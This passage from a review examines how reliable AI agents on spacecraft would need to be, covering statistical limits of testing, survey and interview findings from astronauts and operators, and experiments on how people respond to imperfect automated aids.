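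It can also disappear after a single failure. If the first assessor believes that even a good agent errs at least once in a million demands, one failure raises the total from 830 tests to about 7,700. Salako and Muhammad describe a worse case, in which the assessor knows whether a monitor's failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. If a good monitor might almost never make that kind of error, the assessor's worst-case confidence falls to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation can restore it. An assessor whose records don't distinguish the two kinds of error would miss this drop and might be far too optimistic. This is a real risk for a spacecraft with a slow link, which may send home only a brief summary of each failure.

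Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that testing can be futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence that the system is reliable enough. When test outcomes may be correlated, a long series of successes can eventually lower that confidence.

Engineers can run far more tests in simulation than on hardware. Hanson and Beard's *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification* describes how NASA engineers simulate a launch many times, randomly varying the winds, engine performance and other inputs. Showing that a requirement holds in 99.865% of cases with 90% confidence takes 1,705 runs without a violation. But if the models are wrong, the engineers are "just playing with incorrect statistics".

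Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long test runs feasible. The main remaining doubts are whether the simulation matches the real environment and whether the results are judged correctly, and these limit what any number of runs can show. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator omits a real effect that would make the agent fail one time in ten. The overall probability of failure on a demand is then at least 0.001, even after three million simulated runs without a failure.

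Averages over simulated conditions can mislead too. Hanson and Beard distinguish quantities that vary between flights from those that are fixed but unknown. Suppose one possible landing site in ten has soft soil, and a rover's agent fails on a tenth of drives there but never fails elsewhere. If the simulator picks a new site for each drive, the agent's average reliability per drive is 0.99. The real rover lands at only one site, so its reliability per drive will be either 1 or 0.9 throughout the mission. Engineers can avoid this mistake by simulating the worst plausible site separately.

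Unlike testing, formal proof can cover every possible input. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues consider proofs about neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft control, because the methods handle only small problems over short periods. A small monitor that checks the agent's actions is a more promising candidate for proof. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system with it in mind.

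Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a perfect proof may rest on a wrong mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For example, a proof that a monitor always keeps a spacecraft 100 metres from a station might assume that the range sensor is accurate and the thrusters respond. In 2011 the two researchers complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof should add.

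### Agents that learn from data

Learned agents differ in how well they fit this statistical framework. A neural network that steers a satellite is typically frozen after training and gives the same output for the same input, so Butler and Finelli's model of software failure still applies. A large language model may give different answers to the same question. Zhao points out that small changes in wording can also alter its behaviour, and that earlier exchanges can make its errors depend on one another. If astronauts used such a model to diagnose faults, testers would need to vary the phrasing of each problem and repeat it several times, and they couldn't count every repetition as an independent trial.

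Zhao argues that a reliability claim for a language model must specify the users, their requirements and the version of the service. Two crews using the same model could see different failure rates because they ask for different kinds of help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to argue that agents also need repeatable behaviour, predictable failures and limits on the harm they can do, none of which can be judged well from an overall success rate.

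### Which expectations can be tested

Engineers can use testing to show that an agent is 99% reliable per demand, and often 99.9%, if they can reproduce the conditions of use and judge the results. Fast, trustworthy simulators may let them demonstrate higher reliability. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since this depends on the system and the evidence available. If an agent controls something deadly and has no backup, the reliability people require will usually be too high to demonstrate by testing.

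Adding a backup to catch the agent's errors can make the requirement testable. Under the 1 in 270 crew-loss limit, the agent with 1,000 potentially fatal demands would need about 809,000 error-free tests to support an error rate of one in 270,000. If a backup catches 99 of every 100 errors, the agent's own error rate can be as high as one in 2,700, which takes about 8,100 error-free tests to support. Another 299 tests would support the 99% figure if engineers deliberately introduced an error in each and the backup caught every one. However, the introduced errors must resemble the agent's real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a situation in which one program fails is likely to be difficult for another, so the backup may perform worst in the cases where the agent fails.

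## What operators say they expect

Engineers can show by testing that an agent is right on 99% of demands. The same figure appears in one of the few attempts to ask astronauts how reliable an AI system on their spacecraft would have to be. Other researchers have questioned or observed operators on the ground, who often talked about explanations and who makes the final decision but hardly mentioned error rates.

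### What NASA's astronauts and analog astronauts asked for

Anderson (2026) surveyed two NASA offices in June and July 2025 for *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University. Anderson invited 73 people in the astronaut office and 50 in the analog astronaut office, whose members take part in simulated missions on Earth. Of the 123 invited, 27 began the anonymous web questionnaire and 25 finished it. Eight of the 27 had flown in space and 17 had been analog astronauts. Two-thirds were somewhat familiar with AI, and just over half had used AI or automation where the stakes were high.

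Anderson's hypothesis was that astronauts would want a human to hold the override and to respond to emergencies. The core of the questionnaire was four scenarios, always in this order:

- **Life support.** The AI sets the cabin's temperature, pressure and humidity, and rations food and water.
- **Routine checks.** The AI checks propellant, trajectory and equipment, and inspects the spacecraft inside and out.
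- **A failed scrubber.** The main device for removing carbon dioxide from the air breaks down and a backup takes over. The AI could find the fault and perhaps fix it.
- **A hull puncture.** A micrometeorite makes a small hole in the hull, and the crew will suffocate if nobody deals with it at once.

For each one, respondents chose how much the AI should do, how reliable it had to be, how fully it should explain itself and whether a person should be able to override it.

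Respondents most often wanted the AI to act as an "assistant" that executes commands under supervision, although preferences varied between scenarios. In the scenario with the strongest demand for reliability, 92% of respondents (23 of 25) wanted the AI to be at least 99% error-free. Demand for full explanations peaked at 84% (21 of 25). On the AI's general role in decisions, 16 of the 27 respondents favoured collaboration and 14 favoured human decisions with AI as a tool, with at least three choosing both, and nobody preferred full autonomy.

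Most respondents "somewhat" trusted AI in high-stakes settings, and few trusted it fully. Most were uncomfortable with it making critical decisions without a human. They would accept only minimal risk from AI failures in life support, navigation and emergency response, but would accept more when it was running a scientific experiment. All respondents wanted to help develop and train any system they would fly with.

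Nearly all the respondents wanted human override to be possible in every case. This is stricter than NASA's human-rating standard, which allows exceptions and requires an automatic abort if the launch vehicle is about to fail. None of the four scenarios covers such an abort, so someone who rejected full autonomy as a general role might still want one.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

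Anderson puts the margin of error at about 17.6 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The calculation is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) × √(98 / 122) ≈ 0.176

where the last factor allows for the fact that the 25 respondents made up a fifth of the whole group. The formula assumes that opinion splits evenly, which gives the widest margin. For a result of 92%, it gives about 9.5 points, although the approximation becomes poor so close to 100%.

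Both margins assume a random sample, but the respondents selected themselves, and Anderson warns that people with strong opinions or a particular interest in AI may have been more likely to take part. Without that assumption, the share among all 123 people could be anywhere from 19% to 98%, because 23 insisted on 99% or more, two didn't, and 98 gave no answer. Those who didn't answer have no obvious reason to accept unreliable life support, so the true share is probably high. But the 92% figure deserves little weight, especially since it is the highest of four results and would have moved by four points if one respondent had answered differently.

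None of the 27 preferred full autonomy, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 11 of the 123 preferring it.

The main problem is that "error-free" could refer to single decisions, days or whole missions, and a larger sample would not fix that. If a life-support system adjusted the cabin once a minute and got 99% of its adjustments right, it would make about 14 mistakes a day, most of them perhaps too small to notice. A hull puncture might happen once in a mission or never, and responding correctly to 99% of punctures would mean that one crew in a hundred with a punctured hull got the wrong response. Each of these meanings is reasonable, and different respondents probably had different ones in mind.

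The top band, "99%+", also covers a wide range. It includes both the 99.9% reliability that the FAA requires of a rocket's flight safety system and 99% reliability, which means ten times as many failures. A respondent who chose it might have wanted either, or something far stricter.

The questions about acceptable risk are similarly ambiguous. A respondent who accepts "severe" risk in a scientific experiment may mean that failures could be frequent or that a single failure could do a lot of damage. The answers make sense as a ranking of tasks, since a ruined experiment usually harms nobody, but they don't establish how many failures respondents would accept.

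Respondents could also give the top rating to reliability, explanation and override all at once, because they rated each separately. Anderson calls the scenario questions "discrete choice tasks", but that term usually describes a choice between packages, for example a more reliable system that explains little and a less reliable one that explains a lot. The results show that respondents valued reliability, explanation and override, but not what they would give up if they couldn't have all three.

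Anderson found that the demand for high reliability grew as the scenarios became more severe. The fixed order of the scenarios makes this hard to confirm. Someone who has chosen one band for life support may choose a higher one for a hull puncture just to show that it is worse, and by the fourth round of the same questions some people will be answering without much thought. The scenarios also don't consistently increase in severity, because life support, where a failure can kill a crew, comes before routine checks. They differ, too, in the kind of work the AI does and how long a person would have to correct it. A backup is already cleaning the air in the scrubber scenario, while the puncture leaves little time to respond. Any of these differences could explain a rise in the later scenarios, and Anderson reports counts and percentages without testing whether the rise could be due to chance.

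### Where the respondents disagreed

Twenty people added comments at the end of the questionnaire. An automated analysis rated 70% of the comments as neutral in tone, but that rating doesn't show how much some of the writers disagreed.

One respondent wanted the AI frozen before launch, so that engineers could run simulations and check scenarios on an identical version on the ground. Anderson's own proposals instead assume a system that keeps learning during the mission and is checked periodically. Freezing the agent has a statistical advantage, because every update weakens the evidence from earlier tests, but a frozen agent would repeat its mistakes all the way to Mars. Another respondent doubted that a learning agent would be any better, arguing that people improve because they feel bad about their errors and an AI can only imitate that feeling. This argument is less convincing, because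 software can improve without feeling bad. The same respondent's complaint that current AI makes false statements with confidence is stronger. The respondent wrote that a human crewmate who did that would lose their place on the flight early in training.

Although 84% wanted full explanations, the comments also show disagreement about how much an AI should have to explain. One person pointed out that the best-performing systems may be impossible to explain even in theory, and would be more comfortable with an AI that could be shown to beat human performance than with one that could account for every decision. Another would accept an AI assistant in an emergency only if it could fully explain its suggestions and its reasoning. A third proposed brief explanations during time-critical events and detailed ones afterwards, from the logs. The third proposal seems the most practical, because a crew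 may have no time to read a full explanation while the cabin is losing air, but the detailed explanation would arrive too late to help them catch an error.

One respondent based every answer about risk on the worst thing a wrong action could do and whether it would happen faster than a person could prevent it. This respondent would tolerate more failures where someone could step in. The US military's safety standard grades software in a similar way. By the same reasoning, the AI could be less reliable in the scrubber emergency than in the puncture emergency, because the backup gives the crew time to check the AI's diagnosis.

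One respondent would not accept any success rate, citing an old IBM maxim that a computer cannot be held accountable and so must not make decisions. Another took almost the opposite view of the long run, writing that people were once nervous about many autonomous technologies that they now trust fully and that are safer without human intervention.

In another comment, a respondent asked what the crew would do if the micrometeorite in the puncture scenario hit the computer that runs the AI, along with all its backups. The same impact could then create the need for the agent and disable it, so tests on an intact computer would overstate how reliable the agent would be in that emergency.

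### Operations staff in Europe

Ground operators have also raised the problem of explanation. Hülsmann and Förstner (2023), in *AI-Based Spacecraft Operations and the Issue of Lacking Trust*, describe a questionnaire meant to find out why space operations professionals in Germany and the rest of Europe distrust AI-based systems, and what tools or standards might help. Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations*, summarise its finding that the main barriers to wider use are a lack of trust and the "black-box" character of AI models, which means users can't see how a model reaches its answers.

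In their conference abstract, Hülsmann and Förstner already give operators' mistrust of black boxes as a reason for doing the survey, and they attribute it to operators with no experience of AI. They don't report how many operators responded or what error rate they would accept. The survey therefore supports a claim about the kind of worry operators have, but doesn't show how common or strong it is.

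The worry about black boxes is also separate from statistical reliability. Engineers can measure a black box's error rate as well as any other system's, but an operator can't easily tell whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a model correctly identifies 99% of faults. An operator who can recognise the remaining 1% can safely use the model for everything else, whereas one who can't must either check every answer or accept the errors.

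Kotowski and colleagues worked with the European Space Agency on tools that explain a model's output. In workshops with expert users, they developed a report on anomalies in satellite telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to Earth. Users in different roles needed different explanations. The tool gives mission managers a short account of the anomaly and its cause so that they can decide quickly. Operations engineers can see which measurements the anomaly affected most, in order of importance, and compare the anomalous signal with what a normal one would have looked like. AI engineers can use the tool to investigate false alarms. "Fully explainable", a very popular answer in Anderson's survey, could mean any of these kinds of explanation.

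### Decisions that operators want to keep

Interviews let researchers find out what operators mean, but their samples are even smaller. The US Space Force tracks objects in orbit with telescopes around the world, and has a prototype system called MACHINA that decides where to point each one. An operator gives MACHINA an objective, such as keeping track of a particular satellite, and the software turns it into a schedule of observations. For *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) interviewed MACHINA's users and likely future users while the developers were still working on the interface. The interviewers used cognitive task analysis, which takes experts through real decisions to find out what makes those decisions difficult.

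The paper mentions eight interviewees in its text but lists seven in its table. Their experience ranged from nine months to 40 years. Three tested new features as part of MACHINA's development, so they knew the system far better than an ordinary user. Most of the others came from a squadron that watches for threats to satellites. Recording was forbidden in their building, so the researchers relied on handwritten notes.

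Fitzgerald and colleagues drew 22 requirements from the interviews and published some of them. The operators wanted to know why MACHINA had chosen a schedule, to preview how it would play out, and to see an object's history so that they could spot unusual behaviour. None of the published requirements specifies an error rate.

Operators can tolerate many missed observations, which are routine in this work, because they can often wait for the next one. But a few objects matter so much that a single miss requires immediate action, so the operators wanted to mark certain observations as critical and receive an alert if one failed. Fitzgerald and colleagues also recommend that the system display how often it fails to observe an object within the interval the operator has set. With these features, operators could set their own standard for each object, which would be more useful than one success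 rate for the whole network.

The operators were unwilling to delegate priority-setting at all. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," said one. Their reason was that people have information the software lacks, such as news of political events or of a change in what a commander wants. Another operator wanted to approve every schedule before the system carried it out. These objections don't depend on how often MACHINA makes mistakes. It could produce the best possible schedule for the priorities in its database and still point the telescopes at the wrong objects if those priorities were out of date.

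Operators sometimes don't yet know what they want. For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), Chan, Argueta and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, for about ten hours in total. Nine were from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs both missions. The interviews covered how scientists and engineers plan a rover's day, not how reliable an agent should be. Scientists typically begin with a rough idea of what they might observe, then refine it as new data arrive and as engineers tell them what the rover has the power and time to do. Some of the jobs this process depends on, such as translating between scientists and engineers, did not emerge until months after operations began.

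Chan and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't expect scientists to tell an agent everything they want. This makes errors difficult to count. For example, a rover might photograph the rock that best fits Monday's instructions, but by Tuesday the scientists have seen new data and would have chosen a different one. They may call the rover's choice a mistake even though it did what they asked. Before anyone can say that an agent makes the right choice 99% of the time, they have to decide whose judgement counts as right, and when.

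The researchers expect operators to trust an agent more if it analyses risks accurately, communicates them clearly and recognises the wider aims of the mission. They inferred this from how human teams work and did not test it. Seven of the ten interviewees had coordinating roles, so they may have considered coordination more important than, say, a specialist in the rover's batteries would.

### When the plan is only a probability

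A mock operation at JPL came closer to showing how people react when they can't be sure what an agent will do. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team invented a mission to Neptune and its moon Triton and had six people run part of it over three days. Four were practitioners from JPL's flight projects: a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data manager. The other two, a scientist and an autonomy engineer, belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario.

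At the start, the participants learned that the imaginary spacecraft had detected an unexpected plume on Triton. They wrote a plan for it to photograph the plume only if its own software found that the plume was still there. The new observation competed with others already in the plan. On the second day, they examined detailed predictions from 10,000 simulated runs and sent the plan to the spacecraft. On the third, they had to work out what it had done. It had photographed the plume, but then its camera had reset, and it had observed only the less important of the remaining targets.

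In ordinary planning, a team decides which observations to include. Here, the predictions shifted the scientists' debate to how to rank the observations, because they could include more than the spacecraft was likely to complete. The autonomy engineer commented that the top items would almost certainly happen and the bottom ones almost certainly wouldn't, and that nobody would know where the cutoff lay until the spacecraft ran the plan.

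Adding the new observation cut the chance of one scientist's existing observation from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that the plan had jeopardized it, and the group looked for compromises, including ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. The scientist would have pushed harder if the plumes had been very important and could not have been photographed later. The telescope operators also distinguished between missed observations that can wait and those that can't. Anderson's respondents may have been right to tolerate more risk in science than in life support, but a scientist with only one chance at an observation might disagree.

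The 70% is the chance that the picture arrives, which is different from the agent's reliability. The spacecraft might skip the observation because another target took too long or the camera reset, and in both cases the software could have made the best decision available. An operator who judged the agent by whether the picture arrived would score a faultless agent at 70%. If operators and engineers don't agree on this distinction before a mission, they may later disagree about whether the agent worked.

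Low probabilities also mattered to the participants. A 2% chance that the spacecraft would capture all the plumes of interest appeared only in the detailed simulations, after the main negotiation. One scientist complained that a team could spend a month arguing over which observation to sacrifice and then learn that it might not have to sacrifice any.

Castano and colleagues report broadly favourable results. Participants generally completed their tasks, and those who analysed the returned data compared predictions with outcomes to reconstruct the agent's choices. But a facilitator operated the prototype screens for them, and two of the six participants came from the team whose tools were being tested. The researchers included the camera reset to evaluate trust, but published no measure of whether participants' trust in the agent changed afterwards. The study is better evidence of how operators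 negotiate over an uncertain plan than of how much failure they would tolerate.

### Aviation professionals and military experts

Larger surveys exist outside the space sector. In a survey that closed in January 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked aviation professionals to rate eight hypothetical uses of AI on scales from 1 to 7. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) analysed the 231 valid responses. The average score for comfort, trust and acceptance together was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4, and trust was the lowest of the three at 4.28. Although three-quarters of respondents worked directly with AI-based systems, 74% of all respondents (171) found at least one of the eight uses unacceptable.

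Allocating airlines to airport terminals had the highest comfort score, 4.88. Mistakes there are mostly an inconvenience, so the score fits the tolerance Anderson found for scientific experiments. But danger doesn't explain the rest of the ranking. Software that takes over from a pilot and abandons a landing averaged 4.46, while software that only monitors a pilot's body for signs of workload averaged 4.18. The objections to monitoring were largely about privacy and professional threats. A system that replaces air traffic controllers had the lowest score, 3.62. Controllers feared they would lose the skills to take over if it failed, and one of Anderson's respondents had the same fear about engineers on board a spacecraft. Better reliability would make such takeovers rarer, so people would get even less practice at them.

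For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 experts in military command and control to help design a simulated task for research on teams of people and AI. All 12 worked for the company that ran the study. On a five-point scale of agreement, they gave an average of 4.25 to the statement that an agent must watch for conditions in which it is likely to fail and warn its teammates not to rely on it. McCarthy and colleagues also conclude that the experts wanted to hold agents to the same standards as humans and add further requirements, such as analysing several streams of data at high speed. That conclusion has weaker support, because only one of the 12 asked for the same standards as humans.

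Holding an agent to a human standard makes intuitive sense, and the astronaut who would accept an unexplained AI if it outperformed humans was asking for something similar. Anyone applying this standard has to decide which human performance to use as the baseline, because people misdiagnose problems far more often under stress and time pressure than in good conditions.

### The missing numbers

The largest gap in this evidence is that the studies include no figure from flight controllers for how often an agent may be wrong, although controllers monitor spacecraft data and know how often alarms are false. The studies also include no such figure from the people who run large satellite constellations, where automated decisions are most frequent. Controllers may soon need to set a figure, because Schefels, Hartmann and colleagues have tested large language models for spacecraft operations at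 the German Space Operations Center. One test scenario requires the flight control team for Columbus, Europe's laboratory on the space station, to find information quickly.

The studies also contain little about predictions. Anderson asked how reliable an AI would have to be and whether respondents trusted AI in general, but not how reliable they thought a particular system would be. The answers therefore can't show whether respondents thought such a system would meet their own standard.

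One of Anderson's respondents suggested adding a comment box beside each question because the answers depended on so many assumptions. Researchers could instead state the assumptions in the question. They could ask a flight controller to imagine an agent that reconfigures a satellite's power system about once a week, with ten minutes for someone on the ground to reverse a bad choice before it damages the battery. The controller would then choose between an agent that errs once in 100 reconfigurations and explains each one, and an agent that errs once in 1,000 and explains none. If the researchers varied the error rates, the time available and the damage, and presented the scenarios in random order, they could find out how much extra reliability a controller would require to give up the explanation or the ten minutes.

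## How people respond when an agent's reliability is varied in experiments

Surveys record how reliable people say an agent must be, but an operator who intends to check every answer may stop after the first twenty. In an experiment, researchers can make the agent fail at a chosen moment and see who notices. Several experiments have used simulated space tasks, mostly with students, but only some varied how often the agent was wrong. Much of the other evidence comes from military studies and general research on automation.

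### A life-support aid that makes its first mistake

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran two experiments with AutoCAMS, which simulates the life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck valve. The operator must then identify which of nine faults it is, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the one-minute repair.

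The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. The other three had an automated aid that named the fault. In one of these groups, the aid also listed the actions to take, and in another it carried them out once the student approved the diagnosis. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis against the instruments. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the 19th wrong, so it was 95% reliable over the session.

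Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. The acceptance rate ranged from 36% to 50% across the three aided groups, but with groups this small the differences could easily be due to chance.

Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of the session would show that those 11 students had verified the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it went through the readings at their normal pace.

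The aid still did more good than harm. When the aid was right, students who had it were right about 100% of the time, while the unaided group averaged 91% over the same period. Over all 19 faults, aided students made about 0.4 mistakes each and unaided students about 1.7. The aid prevented about three-quarters of the mistakes, but nearly all of the remaining ones came when the aid was wrong.

In the second experiment, 88 students used the version of the aid that carries out repairs. The researchers varied how many correct diagnoses the students saw before the final wrong one, and whether the aid had also been wrong at the start.

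| Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnosis at the start? | Aid's reliability over the session | Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 83% | 6 of 22 |
| 5 | Yes | 71% | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | No | 95% | 3 of 22 |
| 20 | Yes | 91% | 2 of 22 |

Whether students had seen the aid fail mattered more than its overall reliability. Nine of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). The length of the successful run made no significant difference.

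The early failure also affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust, so measuring trust alone would have suggested that the effect wore off. Their ratings of trust in the aid dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they looked at 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure.

These results suggest that trainers should let operators see an agent fail before they depend on it. But what operators learn from one kind of failure may not carry over to another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a process-control simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training became more careful about alarms but no better at catching wrong diagnoses. Trainers would therefore have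 to demonstrate each kind of failure, including kinds that nobody has seen yet.

Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, they completed 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest, which they could confirm only by intervening in the system. The group whose aid carried out repairs skipped the most steps on the hard faults. When all the students went back to working by hand at the end, that group was also the only aided group that had not improved at keeping the oxygen within limits. An agent that does the whole job may therefore leave its operator less practised at taking over.

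### Two assistants for astronauts

Daphne is a virtual assistant that helps a crew detect, diagnose and resolve faults in a spacecraft's life-support system. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne AT* (Josan, 2022) describes a trial in which each participant tackled five faults with Daphne and five without. Texas A&M University reported that participants resolved more faults in less time with Daphne and had a lower mental workload. Their awareness of the situation did not change significantly.

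Sixteen people with backgrounds similar to astronauts' then used Daphne during four 45-day missions in HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live in isolation as if on a long mission (Josan, 2024, *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*). *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) compares their trust with that of the 12 students in the laboratory. On a standard questionnaire, the students averaged 30.7, while the HERA participants averaged 26.0 when they worked alone and 30.6 when they worked in groups of four.

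The 4.7-point gap between experts working alone and students is weak evidence that the experts are more sceptical. Its standard error is about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance, and the two groups worked in very different surroundings. These trials compared different people and settings, not more and less reliable versions of Daphne. They suggest that such an assistant can help, but they don't show how often it could be wrong before it stopped helping.

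NASA's experiment on self-scheduling has the same limitation. Flight controllers currently plan astronauts' days, but crews far from Earth may have to do more of this themselves. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy* (Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, 2022), 31 people used Playbook, a tool that lets users drag activities onto a timeline and highlights any that break a constraint. Each participant had to fit 24 activities into a day, nine times.

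Trust averaged 5.94 out of 7. It had no significant correlation with participants' general tendency to trust automation, their workload or their planning experience, but it correlated strongly with how attractive (r = 0.69) and efficient (r = 0.64) they found the software. Marquez and colleagues conclude that usability may play a bigger role in how people learn to trust a tool, and recommend studying it further. However, Playbook performed consistently throughout, so the experiment could not measure how much reliability affects trust. If people do trust software more because it is pleasant to use, that is a concern, because a tool can be pleasant to use without being right more often.

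### An agent that misdirects spaceships

*Analysis of Human and Agent Characteristics on Human-Agent Team Performance and Trust* (Hillesheim, 2017), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes an experiment that varied an agent's reliability. Participants played Space Navigator, a tablet game closer to air traffic control than to spaceflight. A coloured spaceship appears every two seconds and has to reach the planet of the same colour without hitting another ship. An agent immediately draws each ship a straight route, which the player can redraw. The agent errs when it sends a ship to the wrong planet. It leaves avoiding collisions to the player.

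Forty-eight people played 12 four-minute games without knowing how reliable the agent was in each. Scores averaged 6,435 with a perfect agent and 6,436 with one that was 95% reliable. They fell to 6,184 at 90%, 5,717 at 80% and 5,406 at 70%. A computer model of the game had predicted a score below 3,000 at 70%, because it did not account for players changing their behaviour to make up for the agent's mistakes.

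An agent that was 95% reliable therefore did not hurt these players' performance, while an AutoCAMS aid with the same reliability led 43% of its users to a wrong diagnosis. This is probably because the players' agent made errors that were easier to see and correct. Players could see at a glance that a red ship was heading for a blue planet, and could redraw its route with one finger. AutoCAMS users had to compare a diagnosis with several readings to tell whether it was wrong. An operator who asks for 95% or 99% reliability may be thinking of only one of these situations.

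Hillesheim also asked players how reliable they thought the agent was. Their estimates averaged 53%, although the agent's true average was 89%, possibly because players counted collisions between ships on routes the agent had drawn as the agent's errors, while Hillesheim did not. Players who found the game more demanding also gave lower estimates, even after allowing for the agent's actual reliability. If operators behave similarly, a low estimate may partly reflect how hard they had to work.

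### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests that what researchers call the "perfect automation schema" may explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. According to this idea, people presume that a machine will not make mistakes, and so judge it harshly when it does.

Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues developed a questionnaire for the schema in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). One part measures high expectations of automation, and the other measures all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly correlated, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that only all-or-none thinking predicted a loss of trust after errors. Someone can therefore expect a great deal of a machine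 and still forgive its mistakes. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes the schema as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure. An astronaut's insistence on 99% reliability doesn't show whether they would abandon the agent after one error.

Evidence that people start out with a higher opinion of machines than of humans is mixed. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), 66% of participants who had to delegate a decision chose an algorithm over a human, although they knew that both were equally accurate. They also followed the algorithm's advice more closely. But *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments, on loans, X-rays and industrial process control, in which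 people trusted human support more than either AI or a conventional decision-support system. The result may depend on who people imagine the human to be. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues) tried to resolve the contradiction with an X-ray task that presented the helper as an AI, an expert or a novice.

The AutoCAMS students fit only half of the schema. Their trust fell sharply after one error, as the schema predicts, but they knew from the start that the aid was imperfect and checked most of its work.

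Even the slow recovery of trust may be reasonable. Under the Bayesian rule that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, an observer who began with no opinion of an agent would put its chance of another success at 21/22, or about 95%, after 20 successes. One failure lowers the estimate to 21/23, or about 91%, and it takes 21 more successes to bring it back to 95%. In general, after n successes and one failure, it takes n + 1 further successes to restore the earlier estimate. An operator whose confidence takes months to return may therefore be responding to the agent's record rather than showing prejudice against machines.

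*The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which people searched an area for hostile targets with the help of an automated system. Researchers led some participants to expect the automation to work well and others to expect it to work poorly. Participants with higher expectations reported more trust, but the groups did not differ significantly in performance.

### When an aid is worse than none

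Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to be worth having. Later researchers usually quote a threshold of about 70%, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives a range of 70–75%. Below that, people may do worse with the aid than without it. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…*, people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

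A single threshold for all tasks is implausible, because a bad aid for an expert may be a good one for a beginner. Suppose an operator accepts the aid's answer without checking on a fraction f of occasions, and otherwise works alone. If the aid is right with probability r and the operator with probability h, together they are right with probability

f × r + (1 − f) × h

The aid then improves accuracy only if its reliability, r, is greater than the person's unaided accuracy, h. A 70% reliable aid helps with a task that people get right 60% of the time, but it lowers accuracy on a task they get right 90% of the time, and lowers it further the more they rely on it. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that a person and an aid together typically perform at a level between what each achieves alone, as this formula implies.

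Real operators can do better than the formula if they know when to check. An aid may also be worth having even if it makes them slightly less accurate, because it frees their attention for other work. But operators may ignore a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people given a fairly accurate aid with confidence ratings used it much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's input.

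Hillesheim argues that agents acting as teammates may need to be more reliable than aids that only advise. In the computer model of Space Navigator, the threshold was just over 90% reliability, and Hillesheim cites an older estimate of 95% for certain team tasks. Results with real players suggest that the model's threshold was too high. Players with a 70% reliable agent scored 5,406 in four minutes, while people playing alone in an earlier experiment averaged 5,027 in five minutes. This comparison is only rough because the players were different and the later experiment had no games without an agent.

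None of these thresholds could serve as a minimum for certification, because they are based on average performance, which counts every missed target equally, while a spacecraft's safety can depend on a single decision. But they do show that an agent can become useful at a reliability far below the 99% that most of the surveyed astronauts insisted on.

### Explaining a mistake does not undo it

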